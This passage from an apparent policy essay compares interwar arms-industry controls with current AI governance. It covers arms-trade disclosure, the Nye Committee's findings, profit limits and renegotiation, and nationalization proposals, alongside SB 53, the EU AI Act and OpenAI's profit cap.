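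The dispute over inspection was more fundamental. Sir John Simon told the Commons on 4 March that a treaty without arms limits called for simpler methods (Hansard, 1935). Earl Stanhope, who had represented Britain at the talks, gave the full case to the House of Lords on 3 April (Hansard). He argued that arms production was continuous, so inspectors would have to visit very often to check a figure. He also argued that because the treaty allowed any number of weapons, a government would simply apologise for any error the inspectors found and correct it, and nobody would bother to falsify a return.

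That last step was weak, because even without a treaty limiting weapons, a government might well hide them from a neighbour it planned to attack or feared provoking. Stanhope's stronger argument was that other countries would refuse to ratify a treaty that required inspection but set no limits. He doubted that the US Senate would let a committee with Japanese members inspect American factories. Britain also hoped to offer inspection later in exchange for limits on arms, so it did not want to concede it for nothing.

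Lord Cecil, a long-standing campaigner for disarmament, found this bargaining plan baffling. He argued that a country that really objected to limits would hardly accept them in return for inspection. He thought visiting a factory was plainly a better check than cross-examining an official in Geneva, though he granted that an over-ambitious treaty might fail. Stanhope had cited the League's control of the drug trade as a success achieved through written returns, but Cecil replied that traffickers were constantly evading the controls.

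Fourteen states supported the American draft by late March, but by then Germany had left the conference and announced conscription, so it was not going to supply the figures that mattered most to France. The committee adopted a report full of reservations on 13 April and never held the planned second reading. In June Stanhope suggested phasing in full disclosure and inspection alongside limits on arms. Washington decided not to compromise unless it had good reason to think that concessions would soon win general acceptance. In September it gave up its delegation's offices in Geneva.

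### Whether openness would have calmed rivals

The Nye Committee had meanwhile collected evidence that arms companies could sell weapons by telling a government what its rival was buying. In 1932 Peruvians seized Leticia, a Colombian port on the Amazon, and the two countries came close to full-scale war. The committee found that munitions companies kept each government "well informed" during the crisis of what the other proposed to buy.

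The committee stated this finding in a single sentence and did not link any particular order to the information, but the finding fits the rest of the evidence. When machine-guns were scarce, sellers could push Bolivia into ordering by warning that Paraguay would otherwise get them. Salesmen were not always needed. After the First World War, Chile bought a considerable fleet from Vickers. Battleships cannot be kept secret for long, and accurate news of the purchase was enough to cause agitation in Argentina, Brazil and Peru.

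Official publication would still have differed from the salesmen's pitches, which were selective, went to one customer at a time and described purchases that might never happen. A table published in Geneva would have reached Colombia and Peru on the same day and covered both. Publication would have helped most when fears of a rival's strength were exaggerated. In 1909 British ministers warned that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts, the newest type of battleship, by early 1912. One source of the alarm was H. H. Mulliner, who ran the Coventry Ordnance Works and wanted naval orders. Germany turned out to have nine, counting battlecruisers, but Britain had already ordered eight ships instead of four.

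Disclosure can therefore calm a rival that overestimates the threat, but it will alarm one that underestimates it. During the Leticia crisis both governments were buying arms, so accurate figures would probably have confirmed their fears. The League's year-books could not have settled such a crisis anyway, because their figures arrived a year or more late.

Disclosure of how firms behaved had a more immediate effect than trade statistics. Newspapers in Lima reported Senate testimony that Peru had overpaid for aircraft and that unnamed people had taken large commissions. Freyre wrote in *The Peruvian Ambassador (Freyre) to the Secretary of State* that his government was anxious to learn more. The Senate committee became wary of such effects, and at its February 1936 hearings it withheld the names of some agents and of the country where they worked because publication might set off a political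 crisis there.

### What AI developers must disclose

California passed the first American law of this kind, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* said the bill followed a "trust, but verify" approach. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that legislators who act early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may act too late, so the law first makes companies produce evidence about the risks. The report's contributors have close ties to its subject. One has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers is now at OpenAI.

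SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, running at 40 percent of their top speed, would take a little over three months to perform that many operations. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Suppose such a developer releases a model above the threshold on 1 March. By then, it must have explained on its website how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident. It must also have published a report on the model, covering its intended uses, the results of the risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators. If the developer discovers a critical safety incident on 10 March, it has until 25 March to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident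 puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The public has no right to see the incident reports. The office also receives regular summaries of the risks from models that the developer uses internally.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the developer discloses | Deadlines | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework and model reports to the public; incidents to the state | Model report by release; incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
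| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar safety documents to the public; incidents to the state | Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Summary of training data to the public; technical details and serious incidents to the European Commission | Notice within two weeks of meeting the main threshold; incidents without undue delay | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
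| US securities law | Covers every listed company, including Anthropic since November 2026 | Finances, main risks and important contracts to investors | Regular reports; some events within four business days | Fines and lawsuits; prison for wilful fraud |

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but gives developers less time to report an incident. It also requires large developers to disclose their main owners to a new office in the state's financial regulator, as the League's commission had wanted arms firms to do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

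California currently relies heavily on what AI developers write about themselves, as the Munitions Control Board relied on firms' own records. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions before it became law. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California law does not require developers to accept outside audits. One newer law creates a voluntary class of approved auditors, and another sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification and auditors based inside the companies.

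European officials have stronger powers. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer that supplies false information, so Stanhope's objection that a false return would have no consequences does not apply. The Act covers American and Chinese developers if they offer their models in the EU. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

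Investors receive a different kind of information. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and a company that sells shares to the American public must publish audited accounts, a description of its main risks and copies of its most important contracts, and must keep this information up to date. A developer that stays private does not have to publish any of this. A company that misleads investors can face lawsuits from them and action by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

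### The federal challenge to state laws

President Trump wants a single national policy for AI. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Moses lists California's laws among the task force's targets. The White House has also asked Congress to override state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law on its own, so these laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them. SB 53 was still in force in mid-November 2026.

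A federal law would not necessarily reduce disclosure. SB 53 allows California to accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, which would spare developers from reporting the same incident twice. But if Congress overrode the state laws without passing its own disclosure rules, an American developer not listed on a stock exchange would have almost no duty to publish safety information in the United States. The European rules would still apply to models it offered in the EU.

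### Models below the threshold

AI transparency laws have a classification problem similar to the League's. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. A law meant to cover the most capable models therefore misses some of them.

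SB 53 does not require a release report for a model below the threshold. The developer's safety framework need not cover the model, and the developer would not have to report an incident in which the model caused deaths. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risks applies only to frontier models, and a model below the threshold does not legally count as one. A company that never trained a model above the threshold would have no duties under the law, however capable its models were.

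The practical gap is smaller for Anthropic. Kaplan wrote "most", which implies that at least one of its models is above the threshold, so the company remains covered as a developer. It also publishes safety reports voluntarily. The legal count of training operations may be higher than an engineer's, because the statute adds the operations used to train an earlier model to those used to modify it. A series of upgrades could therefore take a model over the threshold even if no single training run did. Still, a developer can stop publishing voluntary reports at any time, and its incentive to stop will be strongest when the findings are unfavorable.

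The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations is lower than the 10^26 used by California and New York, so it also covers models between the two. The European Commission can add a model below the threshold to the list because of its abilities or number of users. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. A new state law usually takes effect the following January, and developers may release several models before then.

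Any fixed number will go out of date in this way, as the Diffusion Rule's would have. According to the League of Nations text, the arms committee of 1935 counted a pistol as potentially military only if it weighed more than 630 grammes. That test worked as long as better pistols did not get much lighter, but AI developers have a strong commercial reason to reduce the number of operations they need, apart from any wish to avoid the law.

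A threshold based on what a model can do would track danger more closely, but someone would have to test each model to know whether the law covered it. A developer testing its own models would have a reason not to be thorough. A simpler change would be to keep California's revenue test and drop the one based on computing operations. Large developers would then have to report on some harmless models, and a small company with a dangerous model would not have to report at all. That seems better than exempting the biggest companies' frontier models.

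### What the disclosures reveal about the race

Most of these rules concern safety, so they reveal little about whether a firm is pushing its government to race. The clearest gap is in claims about foreign rivals. SB 53 punishes a large developer for misleading the public about the catastrophic risks of its own frontier models, but no law in the table requires evidence for a claim that a Chinese model is about to overtake them. Securities law covers such a claim only if it would mislead investors, and a prediction about a competitor is hard to prove false. Company filings may still help the public notice when a company tells investors that it has a comfortable lead but tells Congress that it is about to lose it. Lobbying reports add a record of spending.

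Military contracts are only slightly more visible. The European Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for defence, and SB 53 does not require developers to name their customers. A listed company must describe any material part of its business that the government could cancel. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers, including Anthropic. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the full $200 million would be 0.4 percent of a year's sales, which it could reasonably treat as too small to disclose, even though the contract could matter far more to the army than to shareholders. Federal spending records show some of these deals, but the government can keep classified ones out of both those records and company filings.

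The rules reveal more about compute, though mostly to officials. A report filed under SB 53 shows that a model crossed the threshold but not by how much. The European Commission can demand the number of training operations, but must protect any trade secrets it receives. Investors can see roughly how much a listed developer has promised to spend on chips and data centres, which suggests its plans for the next few years. The European notification duty resembles the French proposal of 1935, because a developer that expects to cross the threshold must give notice without waiting for training to finish. But the notice goes to the Commission, not to the US or Chinese government.

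Even a full exchange of figures on compute might not calm either side. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the training compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. In 1909, learning that Germany was building fewer ships than they feared could have reassured the British, because a smaller fleet was weaker. But a model that needed less compute than outsiders assumed is just as capable, and a rival would learn from the correct figure that it could also reach the frontier with fewer chips.

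## Limits on profit

Supporters of profit limits wanted to reduce what firms earned from an arms race, which disclosure rules do not do. They reasoned that a firm with little to gain from a race has less reason to promote one. A shipyard that expects to make $3 million on a cruiser has a strong motive to tell Congress that Japan is building cruisers. If the law lets the yard keep only $1 million, the motive is weaker. The same reasoning applies to selling to both sides of a rivalry or opposing a naval treaty, since firms did those things for money too.

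The theory works best for a limit on total profit. Governments have usually limited the rate of profit instead, so a firm can still earn more by selling more. Under such a limit, three cruisers at $1 million each allow the same profit as one at $3 million, and a shipyard may push harder for a large fleet. According to the Nye Committee's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936), three American shipbuilders had $53.7 million of naval work at stake when the Geneva naval conference opened in 1927. If the law had limited their profit to 10 percent of the price, they could still have lost up to $5.4 million in profit, along with the work that kept their yards open.

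### The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934

The Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934 limited profit on naval contracts to 10 percent of the contract price. It also authorised the President to build the Navy up to the ceilings in the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, so Congress capped the profit on each ship while allowing many more to be built. According to the text published by the Office of the Federal Register, the Navy could sign a contract only if the builder agreed to report its costs under oath, open its books to inspection and pay the Treasury any profit above the limit. Subcontractors had to accept the same terms, except on contracts of $10,000 or less.

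The Nye Committee usually expressed the limit as 11.1 percent of cost, which is equivalent to 10 percent of the price. If the price is $10 million, the profit can be at most $1 million, which leaves a cost of $9 million, and $1 million is 11.1 percent of $9 million.

The cap therefore rises with the cost. A yard may earn $1 million on a ship that costs $9 million to build. If the ship costs $10.8 million, the yard may charge up to $12 million and earn $1.2 million. As long as the Navy pays the higher price, the yard earns $200,000 more because the ship cost $1.8 million more.

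Under a fixed-price contract, a wasteful yard would lose money. But in 1933 and 1934 the shipbuilders' fixed-price bids were too high for the Navy to accept, so it agreed to cover increases in labour and material costs instead. The 1934 contracts set no limit on the increases it would cover. The committee concluded that the Navy was in effect paying cost plus a percentage, the arrangement that had made waste profitable during the First World War.

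Even with a fixed price, a shipyard had a reason to raise its recorded costs. Suppose a yard builds a warship for $8 million and sells it for $10 million, making a $2 million profit and owing the Treasury half of it. If its accountants can move $1 million of general expenses from merchant ships to the warship, the recorded cost becomes $9 million and the yard owes nothing.

The limit also applied separately at each stage of production. An engine maker with costs of $900,000 could charge the shipyard $1 million. The shipyard could then count that $1 million as its own cost and earn another $111,000 on it. Together the two firms could make $211,000 on an engine that cost $900,000 to make, a profit of more than 23 percent.

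### What the Nye Committee found

The committee obtained profit figures for seven warships ordered before the Act. The last column of the table shows what the Act would have allowed, treating the percentages as shares of cost.

| Ship | Builder | Profit | Percentage | Profit under the 1934 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chester | New York Shipbuilding | $2.95 million | 36.9 | $0.89 million |
| Augusta and Houston | Newport News | $2.80 million | 35.0 | $0.89 million |
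| Indianapolis | New York Shipbuilding | $3.01 million | 33.4 | $1.00 million |
| Northampton | Bethlehem | $2.20 million | 25.4 | $0.96 million |
| Ranger | Newport News | $3.05 million | 23.1 | $1.47 million |
| Portland | Bethlehem | $2.06 million | 21.8 | $1.05 million |

The companies supplied these figures themselves. The committee lacked the staff to check them, but the companies had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. Navy officials had been giving congressional committees a much lower profit for the Chester, $983,000.

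On 8 May 1934, six weeks after the Act passed, shipbuilders and their main suppliers met to discuss it. The main question was overhead, the shared expenses, such as managers' pay and machinery, that a yard divides among its jobs. A Bethlehem executive later warned that if one yard charged 60 percent for overhead, another 50 and another 40, officials would ask what was wrong. The president of Sperry Gyroscope thought the tax authorities "would have a hard time resisting" if the whole industry used uniform rules. Du Pont went further than the shipbuilders and asked the Treasury to let it count federal income tax as a cost.

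Mr Parker of New York Shipbuilding told the senators that the companies had only wanted to find out what the Act meant. He denied ever hearing a proposal for one overhead rate at every yard, and argued that naval work cost more because of inspections and design changes. Some of this is plausible, since companies in any industry will discuss a new tax rule with each other. But the minutes record an executive's worry about what would happen if "somebody turns back some money", which is hard to explain as a question about what the Act meant.

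The government was badly placed to challenge the accounts. A cruiser took two or three years to build, final adjustments took another six months, and the company needed six more to close its books, so the Treasury would first see the figures three or four years after work began. Auditors would also have had to examine all of a yard's merchant work to find out whether it had charged merchant-ship expenses to a warship. The Navy had no reliable figures on private costs and denied any duty to enforce the limit.

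The committee found that there was "no effective profit-limitation law today". It first reached that finding in June 1935, before the Treasury could have audited any large ship built under the Act, so the finding was partly a forecast. The committee had good evidence for the forecast, including the companies' record in the war, but the forecast is not evidence of how much profit the yards eventually kept.

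### What replaced the cap

Congress adjusted the limit several times. From 1936 a company could set a loss on one contract against a profit on another, and from 1939 aircraft makers could earn up to 12 percent. In June 1940, as France fell, Congress cut the limit for both ships and aircraft to 8 percent. According to *The United States Renegotiation Board* (Smith, 1969), more and more contractors then refused government work because foreign buyers paid better. Congress withdrew the cut in September.

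In October 1940 Congress suspended the cap for any company subject to a new excess profits tax. The tax applied to a company's total income above a normal level, which the company could set at 95 percent of its average profit in 1936–39 or at a percentage of its capital. The top rate rose from 50 percent in 1940 to 95 percent under the Revenue Act of 1943 (Leibowitz and Zaritsky, *Excess Profits Taxation*, 1974). The Tax Foundation, which is critical of the tax, notes that a postwar credit reduced the 95 percent rate to 85.5 percent.

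Suppose a company averaged $1 million a year before the war and made $3 million in 1944. The law treated $950,000 as its normal profit and exempted another $10,000, so the tax applied to $2.04 million. After the credit, the company kept about $300,000 of this. Moving expenses from merchant ships to warships would not have lowered the tax, because it covered profits from both. But the high rate gave companies less reason to avoid waste, since the Treasury bore most of the cost of each extra dollar they spent. The tax also required officials to decide what a normal year was, and thousands of companies appealed, arguing that their prewar years had been abnormal.

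A court case added pressure for more precise limits. The government had sued Bethlehem to recover part of its profits from the First World War, which came to about 22 percent of cost. The court's special master found no fraud. To show that 22 percent was not unusual, he cited peacetime figures that the Nye Committee had published to shame shipbuilders. In 1942 the Supreme Court upheld the result, which let Bethlehem keep the money, and left Congress to deal with war profits.

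The House voted that March to limit profit on war contracts to a flat 6 percent, but the armed services objected. The *Joint Statement by the War, Navy and Treasury Departments* (1943), issued with the Maritime Commission, gives their reasons. A new producer might spend twice as much as an experienced one on the same article, and under a flat rate it could earn twice the profit for less efficient work. Congress chose renegotiation instead. After a company had delivered its goods, a board reviewed its war business for the year, considered its efficiency, its risk and whose capital it had used, and asked it to refund any excessive profit. The first version of the law defined excessive profit as whatever renegotiation found to be excessive.

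Smith reports that renegotiation recovered about $11 billion on $223 billion of sales, but only about $4 billion after credits for tax, because the Treasury would have collected most of the money anyway. *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* (2010) gives the example of Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, whose refund of $3.25 million for 1942 came to about $600,000 after tax. The same article cites an estimate that renegotiation lowered companies' average margins before tax from 18.5 to 10.8 percent of sales. Renegotiation limited profits much more effectively than the 1934 cap had.

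None of this shows that profit controls slowed rearmament, and the departments did not intend them to. Their joint statement put stimulating "quantity production" first among its principles. Cheaper weapons also let a government buy more of them. Under the 1934 profit limit, the Navy could have bought almost five cruisers like the Chester for what it paid for four.

### OpenAI's cap and the Windfall Clause

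OpenAI limited its investors' profits voluntarily. It began in 2015 as a charity, and in 2019 it set up a company under the charity's control to raise money. The company's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and later investors accepted lower limits. Any returns above these limits would go to the charity.

Under a cap on investors' returns, spending more on a project does not raise the permitted profit, so such a cap avoids the main flaw of the 1934 Act. GAO's *Profit Limitation Legislation* later recommended calculating defence profits on investment for all military goods. OpenAI's cap, however, was so high that it hardly tested whether investors with less to gain would race less. The cap was in force when the company released ChatGPT in 2022 and set off a commercial race.

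OpenAI abandoned its cap on investors' gains in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. Investors now hold ordinary shares with uncapped value, and the charity holds about a quarter of the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that the cap made sense when one company might dominate the field, but not with many strong competitors. SoftBank, a large investor, had made part of its investment conditional on the change. A developer that caps its investors' gains must compete for capital with developers that do not.

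Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. They wanted every AI developer to make the same binding commitment, before anyone knew which would win, to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. In one illustrative version, a company would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, and 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent of output.

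World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the first threshold is $120 billion in annual profit, more than Apple earned in 2025. A developer with a profit of $240 billion would owe $1.2 billion. If its profit reached $2.4 trillion, it would owe about $250 billion. The promise's main attraction is that it costs almost nothing to sign, because the payments are so unlikely. For the same reason, it would hardly affect a company's decisions today.

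Other proposals do not depend on a windfall. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that the government take about 3 percent of the revenue from using AI models. Later that year, Anthropic listed public investment funds with stakes in AI among the policies worth exploring, and Senator Mark Kelly proposed that AI companies pay into a fund to benefit workers and infrastructure. Altman had proposed in 2021 that large companies pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year, with the option of paying in shares, for distribution to all adult Americans. The government already collects a charge on some chip sales to China.

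### What a cap would take from a company that loses money

The 1934 limit would take nothing from OpenAI if it applied today. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A 10 percent cap would have allowed a profit of $1 billion, so the company's result would have to improve by almost $12 billion before it owed anything. The loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report that cites the Wall Street Journal. Fortune (2025) described forecasts in which OpenAI expected its 2028 operating loss to equal about three-quarters of that year's revenue.

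For Anthropic, the answer depends on how profit is measured. Dina reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the same quarter, with an operating loss of $567 million but an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent. The adjusted margin implies a profit of about $2.5 billion, so it must exclude roughly $3.1 billion of costs. Under a 10 percent cap, Anthropic would owe about $850 million on the adjusted figure and nothing on the standard one. The company would have as much reason to argue about definitions as the shipbuilders did in May 1934.

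A wartime excess profits tax would work little better. A new company has no normal years to use as a base, so its exemption would be calculated from its capital. The wartime allowance was 5 percent on capital above $10 million, which for Anthropic would exempt about $4 billion of profit a year on the money from its recent share sale alone. Once profits exceeded the allowance, a very high tax rate would encourage the company to spend them on renting more compute, which is a deductible cost, and this could speed up the AI race.

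The owners' gains are in the value of their shares. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares at $83 each although it was unprofitable under standard accounting rules. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to AP's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026). A cap on profit would not have limited that rise, which added about $250 billion to the company's value, nearly fifteen times its revenue for the previous quarter.

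Levies on revenue or market value would apply even to companies without profits. Three percent of third-quarter revenue is $300 million for OpenAI and about $509 million for Anthropic. Altman's 2.5 percent levy on market value would be $37.5 billion a year for Anthropic at its value at flotation. Anthropic could pay in shares, which would reduce its owners' stakes but leave it with the same cash to buy compute.

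### Sharing the proceeds or slowing the race

A limit on future profits could slow developers by making it harder to raise money. Anthropic received about $79 billion from its share sale, and Ortutay reports that it has committed to spend $70 billion on computing power and infrastructure over the next twelve months. Investors supplied that money because they expect very large profits later. If they believed a law would take most of those profits, they would pay less for the shares, and the company could afford less computing power.

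They would have to believe that the law would last, and they have little reason to. Congress withdrew its 8 percent limit within three months when contractors refused to work under it, and OpenAI dropped its own cap when it needed more capital. The law would also have to cover every American developer, or money would move to the ones it left out. It would not cover Chinese developers, and a government that feared falling behind them might replace the lost private investment with public money. Some people who run AI companies would probably race even for much smaller rewards, because they want to build the technology first or do not trust their rivals with it.

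Most current proposals are milder and would mainly share the proceeds. Sharing could still affect the race, depending on who receives the money. If the winner's profits went partly to people in rival countries, as a worldwide Windfall Clause would allow, their governments would have somewhat less to fear from losing. A national fund that owned shares in American developers would instead add to the pressure to race, because every citizen would gain when those companies got ahead, and any politician who proposed slowing them down would be threatening the dividend.

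## Interwar proposals to nationalize arms manufacture

A profit limit leaves an arms firm in private hands but is meant to weaken its owners' interest in an arms race. Nationalization removes the private owners by transferring the firm or plant to the state. In 1936 most members of the Nye Committee recommended it for American warships, guns and ammunition, a British Royal Commission advised against a state monopoly, and France passed a nationalization law. Supporters expected nationalization to make weapons cheaper and reduce international tension. There is fairly good evidence that it makes weapons cheaper, but very little that it reduces tension.

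### The Nye Committee's four-to-three split

All seven senators endorsed the committee's findings about arms firms. Four signed the recommendation to nationalize, but three preferred stricter supervision, as the Press Association's *Munition Makers* reported in April 1936.

A June 1936 report by the Senate Special Committee Investigating the Munitions Industry, known as the Nye Committee, gave the reasons for and against nationalization. The majority, Senators Nye, Clark, Pope and Bone, wanted the government to own enough plant to build every warship and to make all armour plate, projectiles and gun forgings (rough steel shapes that are machined into guns). They also wanted enough government capacity to make the army's powder, rifles, pistols and machine guns. The proposal would have expanded existing government production, since government yards already built about half of the Navy's ships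 and the Navy already made powder.

The majority argued mainly that firms easily evade regulation, as they were evading the 1934 profit cap. Proper enforcement would have required accountants in every shipyard for at least three years, followed by lawsuits. In a First World War example, auditors at Bethlehem's Fore River yard struck out about $253,000 of charges, but the government gained only $135,000 after paying for the audit. This is good evidence against auditing one ship at a time but weaker evidence against regulation in general, since renegotiation during the Second World War recovered billions of dollars by reviewing each company's war business a full year at a time.

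The majority also argued that effective control of a firm's foreign business would amount to control of its management, so the government might as well own the firm. This was wrong about sales of finished weapons, because from 1940 officials could refuse an export licence without running the company applying for it. But the senators were also worried about patents, secret partnerships with foreign firms and the conduct of agents abroad. To police those, officials would have had to read the firm's letters and approve its contracts, which comes close to managing it.

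A third argument concerned the government's bargaining power in wartime. The companies had insisted on high profits in the First World War because the government could not do without them. State plants would have given the government an alternative, but the majority proposed plants large enough only for peacetime needs, so in a major war the government would again have depended on private firms for most of its weapons.

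The minority, Senators George, Vandenberg and Barbour, feared that towns with state plants would press Congress to keep them at full capacity whatever the country's defence needs. The majority answered that existing state plants had never overloaded the armed services with equipment. Nationalization would not have ended this pressure, but the better evidence against the minority was that private yards already generated it. In 1933 labour groups expecting jobs had helped private shipbuilders win $238 million of public works money for warships. After the armistice of 1918, yards had laid the keels of $181 million worth of destroyers that the Navy no longer needed, which Admiral Pratt explained by saying that a big machine takes time to slow down.

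The minority's second fear was that private firms would forget how to make weapons, leaving the country with nobody to turn to in an emergency. The majority proposed to buy the special tools in advance and install them in private factories when war came. But having the tools would not train workers, and in 1938 Congress authorised small "educational orders" so that private firms could practise making weapons. During the war, the United States government paid for most of the new munitions plants and hired private companies to run many of them, separating ownership from management. Similarly, in Britain the government became the chief source of new industrial capital, according to *Government and Industry*, a chapter of the official history.

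Finally, the minority expected that state plants would be expensive to run below full capacity, and that officials would order more weapons to lower the unit cost. That risk was real, but idle machinery costs money under private ownership too, and steel companies admitted that they already charged the government for it. Those charges do not explain Carnegie Steel's 57.9 percent profit on one armour contract, because profit is calculated after such expenses. Two rival firms had bid $110 and $130 a ton more than Carnegie for the same work.

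### What the cost comparisons showed

According to the committee's preliminary figures, a cruiser of 1927 cost about $2.1 million less to build in a navy yard than in a private yard, and a cruiser of 1929 cost $1.8 million less. In 1933 the lowest navy-yard estimate for a cruiser was $1.1 million below the lowest fixed-price bid from a private yard.

On the four 1927 cruisers for which the committee had profit figures, private yards made an average profit of about $2.7 million a ship, more than the Navy could have saved by using its own yards. If the two sets of figures are comparable, private yards spent roughly half a million dollars less than navy yards on building each ship. Limiting their profit to 10 percent of the price would have saved the Navy about $1.8 million a ship, most of what it could have saved by using its own yards. The figures are therefore a better argument against the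 private yards' prices than against the way they built ships.

A fair comparison must also account for two expenses a state yard avoids, income tax and returns to investors on the capital tied up in its docks. Estimates have a further weakness, because a navy yard that underestimated a ship's cost could ask for more money from the government that had ordered the ship.

The majority said that new facilities to build every ship needed for "a considerable naval race" would cost the Navy as little as $23.6 million. At a saving of $2.1 million a cruiser, they would pay for themselves after about eleven ships. A naval race is an odd measure of success for a report about restraining arms makers, but the senators were promising that nationalization would not slow shipbuilding, to reassure colleagues who feared it would weaken the Navy.

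The committee compared ammunition bids made between 1926 and 1935 by the army's Frankford Arsenal in Philadelphia and by private steel companies. Frankford bid lower than every company on 35 of 71 items. The government also paid to inspect private work, which added an estimated 6.6 percent to its cost. With inspection included, Frankford was cheaper on 48 items.

These were bids, which can differ greatly from costs. The government wanted steel companies to keep making shells, and the committee suspected that this policy had affected Frankford's bids. The 71 items are also a selected group, because Frankford almost never bid when certain smaller firms did. One of those firms, Tredegar, often charged far less than the large steel companies, so the comparison may leave out some of the cheapest private offers.

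An older study, by an army board in 1916, was more favourable to state production. It found that arsenals could have made goods for $9.4 million that the government bought from private firms for about $11.2 million. The saving would have been about 16 percent of what the government paid. The committee gave it as 18.8 percent because it calculated the difference as a share of the arsenals' cost. The gap was widest for heavy shells, while one type of revolver cartridge was slightly cheaper from a private firm.

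### Yardstick plants

A yardstick plant is a state-owned plant kept partly to show what private suppliers' goods ought to cost, so a government can benefit from this knowledge without making everything itself. Franklin Roosevelt popularised the word "yardstick" in 1932, when he argued that a few public power stations would show whether private electricity companies were overcharging.

Suppose a private yard asks $11 million for a cruiser and a navy yard has just built a similar one for $9 million. The Navy can ask the private yard to explain the difference, and can give the order to the navy yard if the explanation is poor. This gives the private yard a reason to lower its price even if the navy yard never receives an order. But this works only if the Navy knows both costs, the two ships are alike, and the navy yard has room to build another.

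The 1926 shell contracts show how much a yardstick could save. On an order for 32,100 shells of four types, Frankford's prices were about half those of Midvale, a private steel company, a difference of about $487,000. In later years, private bids were usually much closer to Frankford's. This is consistent with competition from the arsenal forcing prices down, but the main private bidder had also changed from Midvale to Bethlehem, so the comparison is not conclusive.

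The Navy made poor use of its own yards as a check on private shipbuilders' bids. It was in a hurry for new ships and often had no time to analyse the bids. Navy yards did not learn what speed or fuel consumption private builders were promising until after officials had opened the bids, so they could not estimate the cost of the same ship. The yards also depended on private companies for design, which made them a weaker competitive threat. Private companies had drawn most or all of the plans for the Navy's new light cruisers, aircraft carriers, destroyers and submarines. Shipbuilders still took the threat seriously. One Newport News executive would have preferred no naval bill to one that gave navy yards a share of the money.

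Britain's Royal Commission on the private manufacture of arms, which reported in 1936, recommended something close to this middle course. Labour politicians and peace campaigners had argued that no one should profit from weapons, and that the state factories of the First World War had exposed overcharging by private firms. The commission accepted the need for tighter government control and wanted state factories to make some weapons of every type. But it rejected a state monopoly, largely because it thought the country would need private industry's capacity in a major war. In Hansard (1936), the defence minister Sir Thomas Inskip reminded the Commons of that conclusion and told a Labour member that he did not think state ownership would protect the nation's finances better. Grant cites research showing that rearmament, by then under way, ended the controversy without resolving it.

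### Why the majority exempted aircraft

The Nye majority proposed leaving aircraft makers in private hands because aeroplanes and their engines were "still rapidly developing arts". Naval shells changed little, so a state arsenal could learn to make them well and cheaply, but a fighter might be out of date within a few years. An air force gained from having several design teams try different ideas, because a single state designer might have spent years on the wrong one. The same reasoning would favor leaving AI developers in private hands today, since their models go out of date faster than aircraft did.

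Exempting aircraft nonetheless left a large gap in the plan. Aircraft companies depended almost entirely on government orders or indirect subsidies, as the majority admitted. They were also easier to take over than General Electric and the other mainly civilian companies that the Nye Committee had found among the largest suppliers, because the state would have acquired little business unrelated to war. Aircraft makers also sold eagerly abroad, and Douglas estimated a profit of 30 percent, before commissions, on fighters and attack planes for China. The majority's plan would have nationalized the fairly settled trade in armour plate while leaving aircraft, the fastest-growing trade, in private hands.

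### The French law of August 1936

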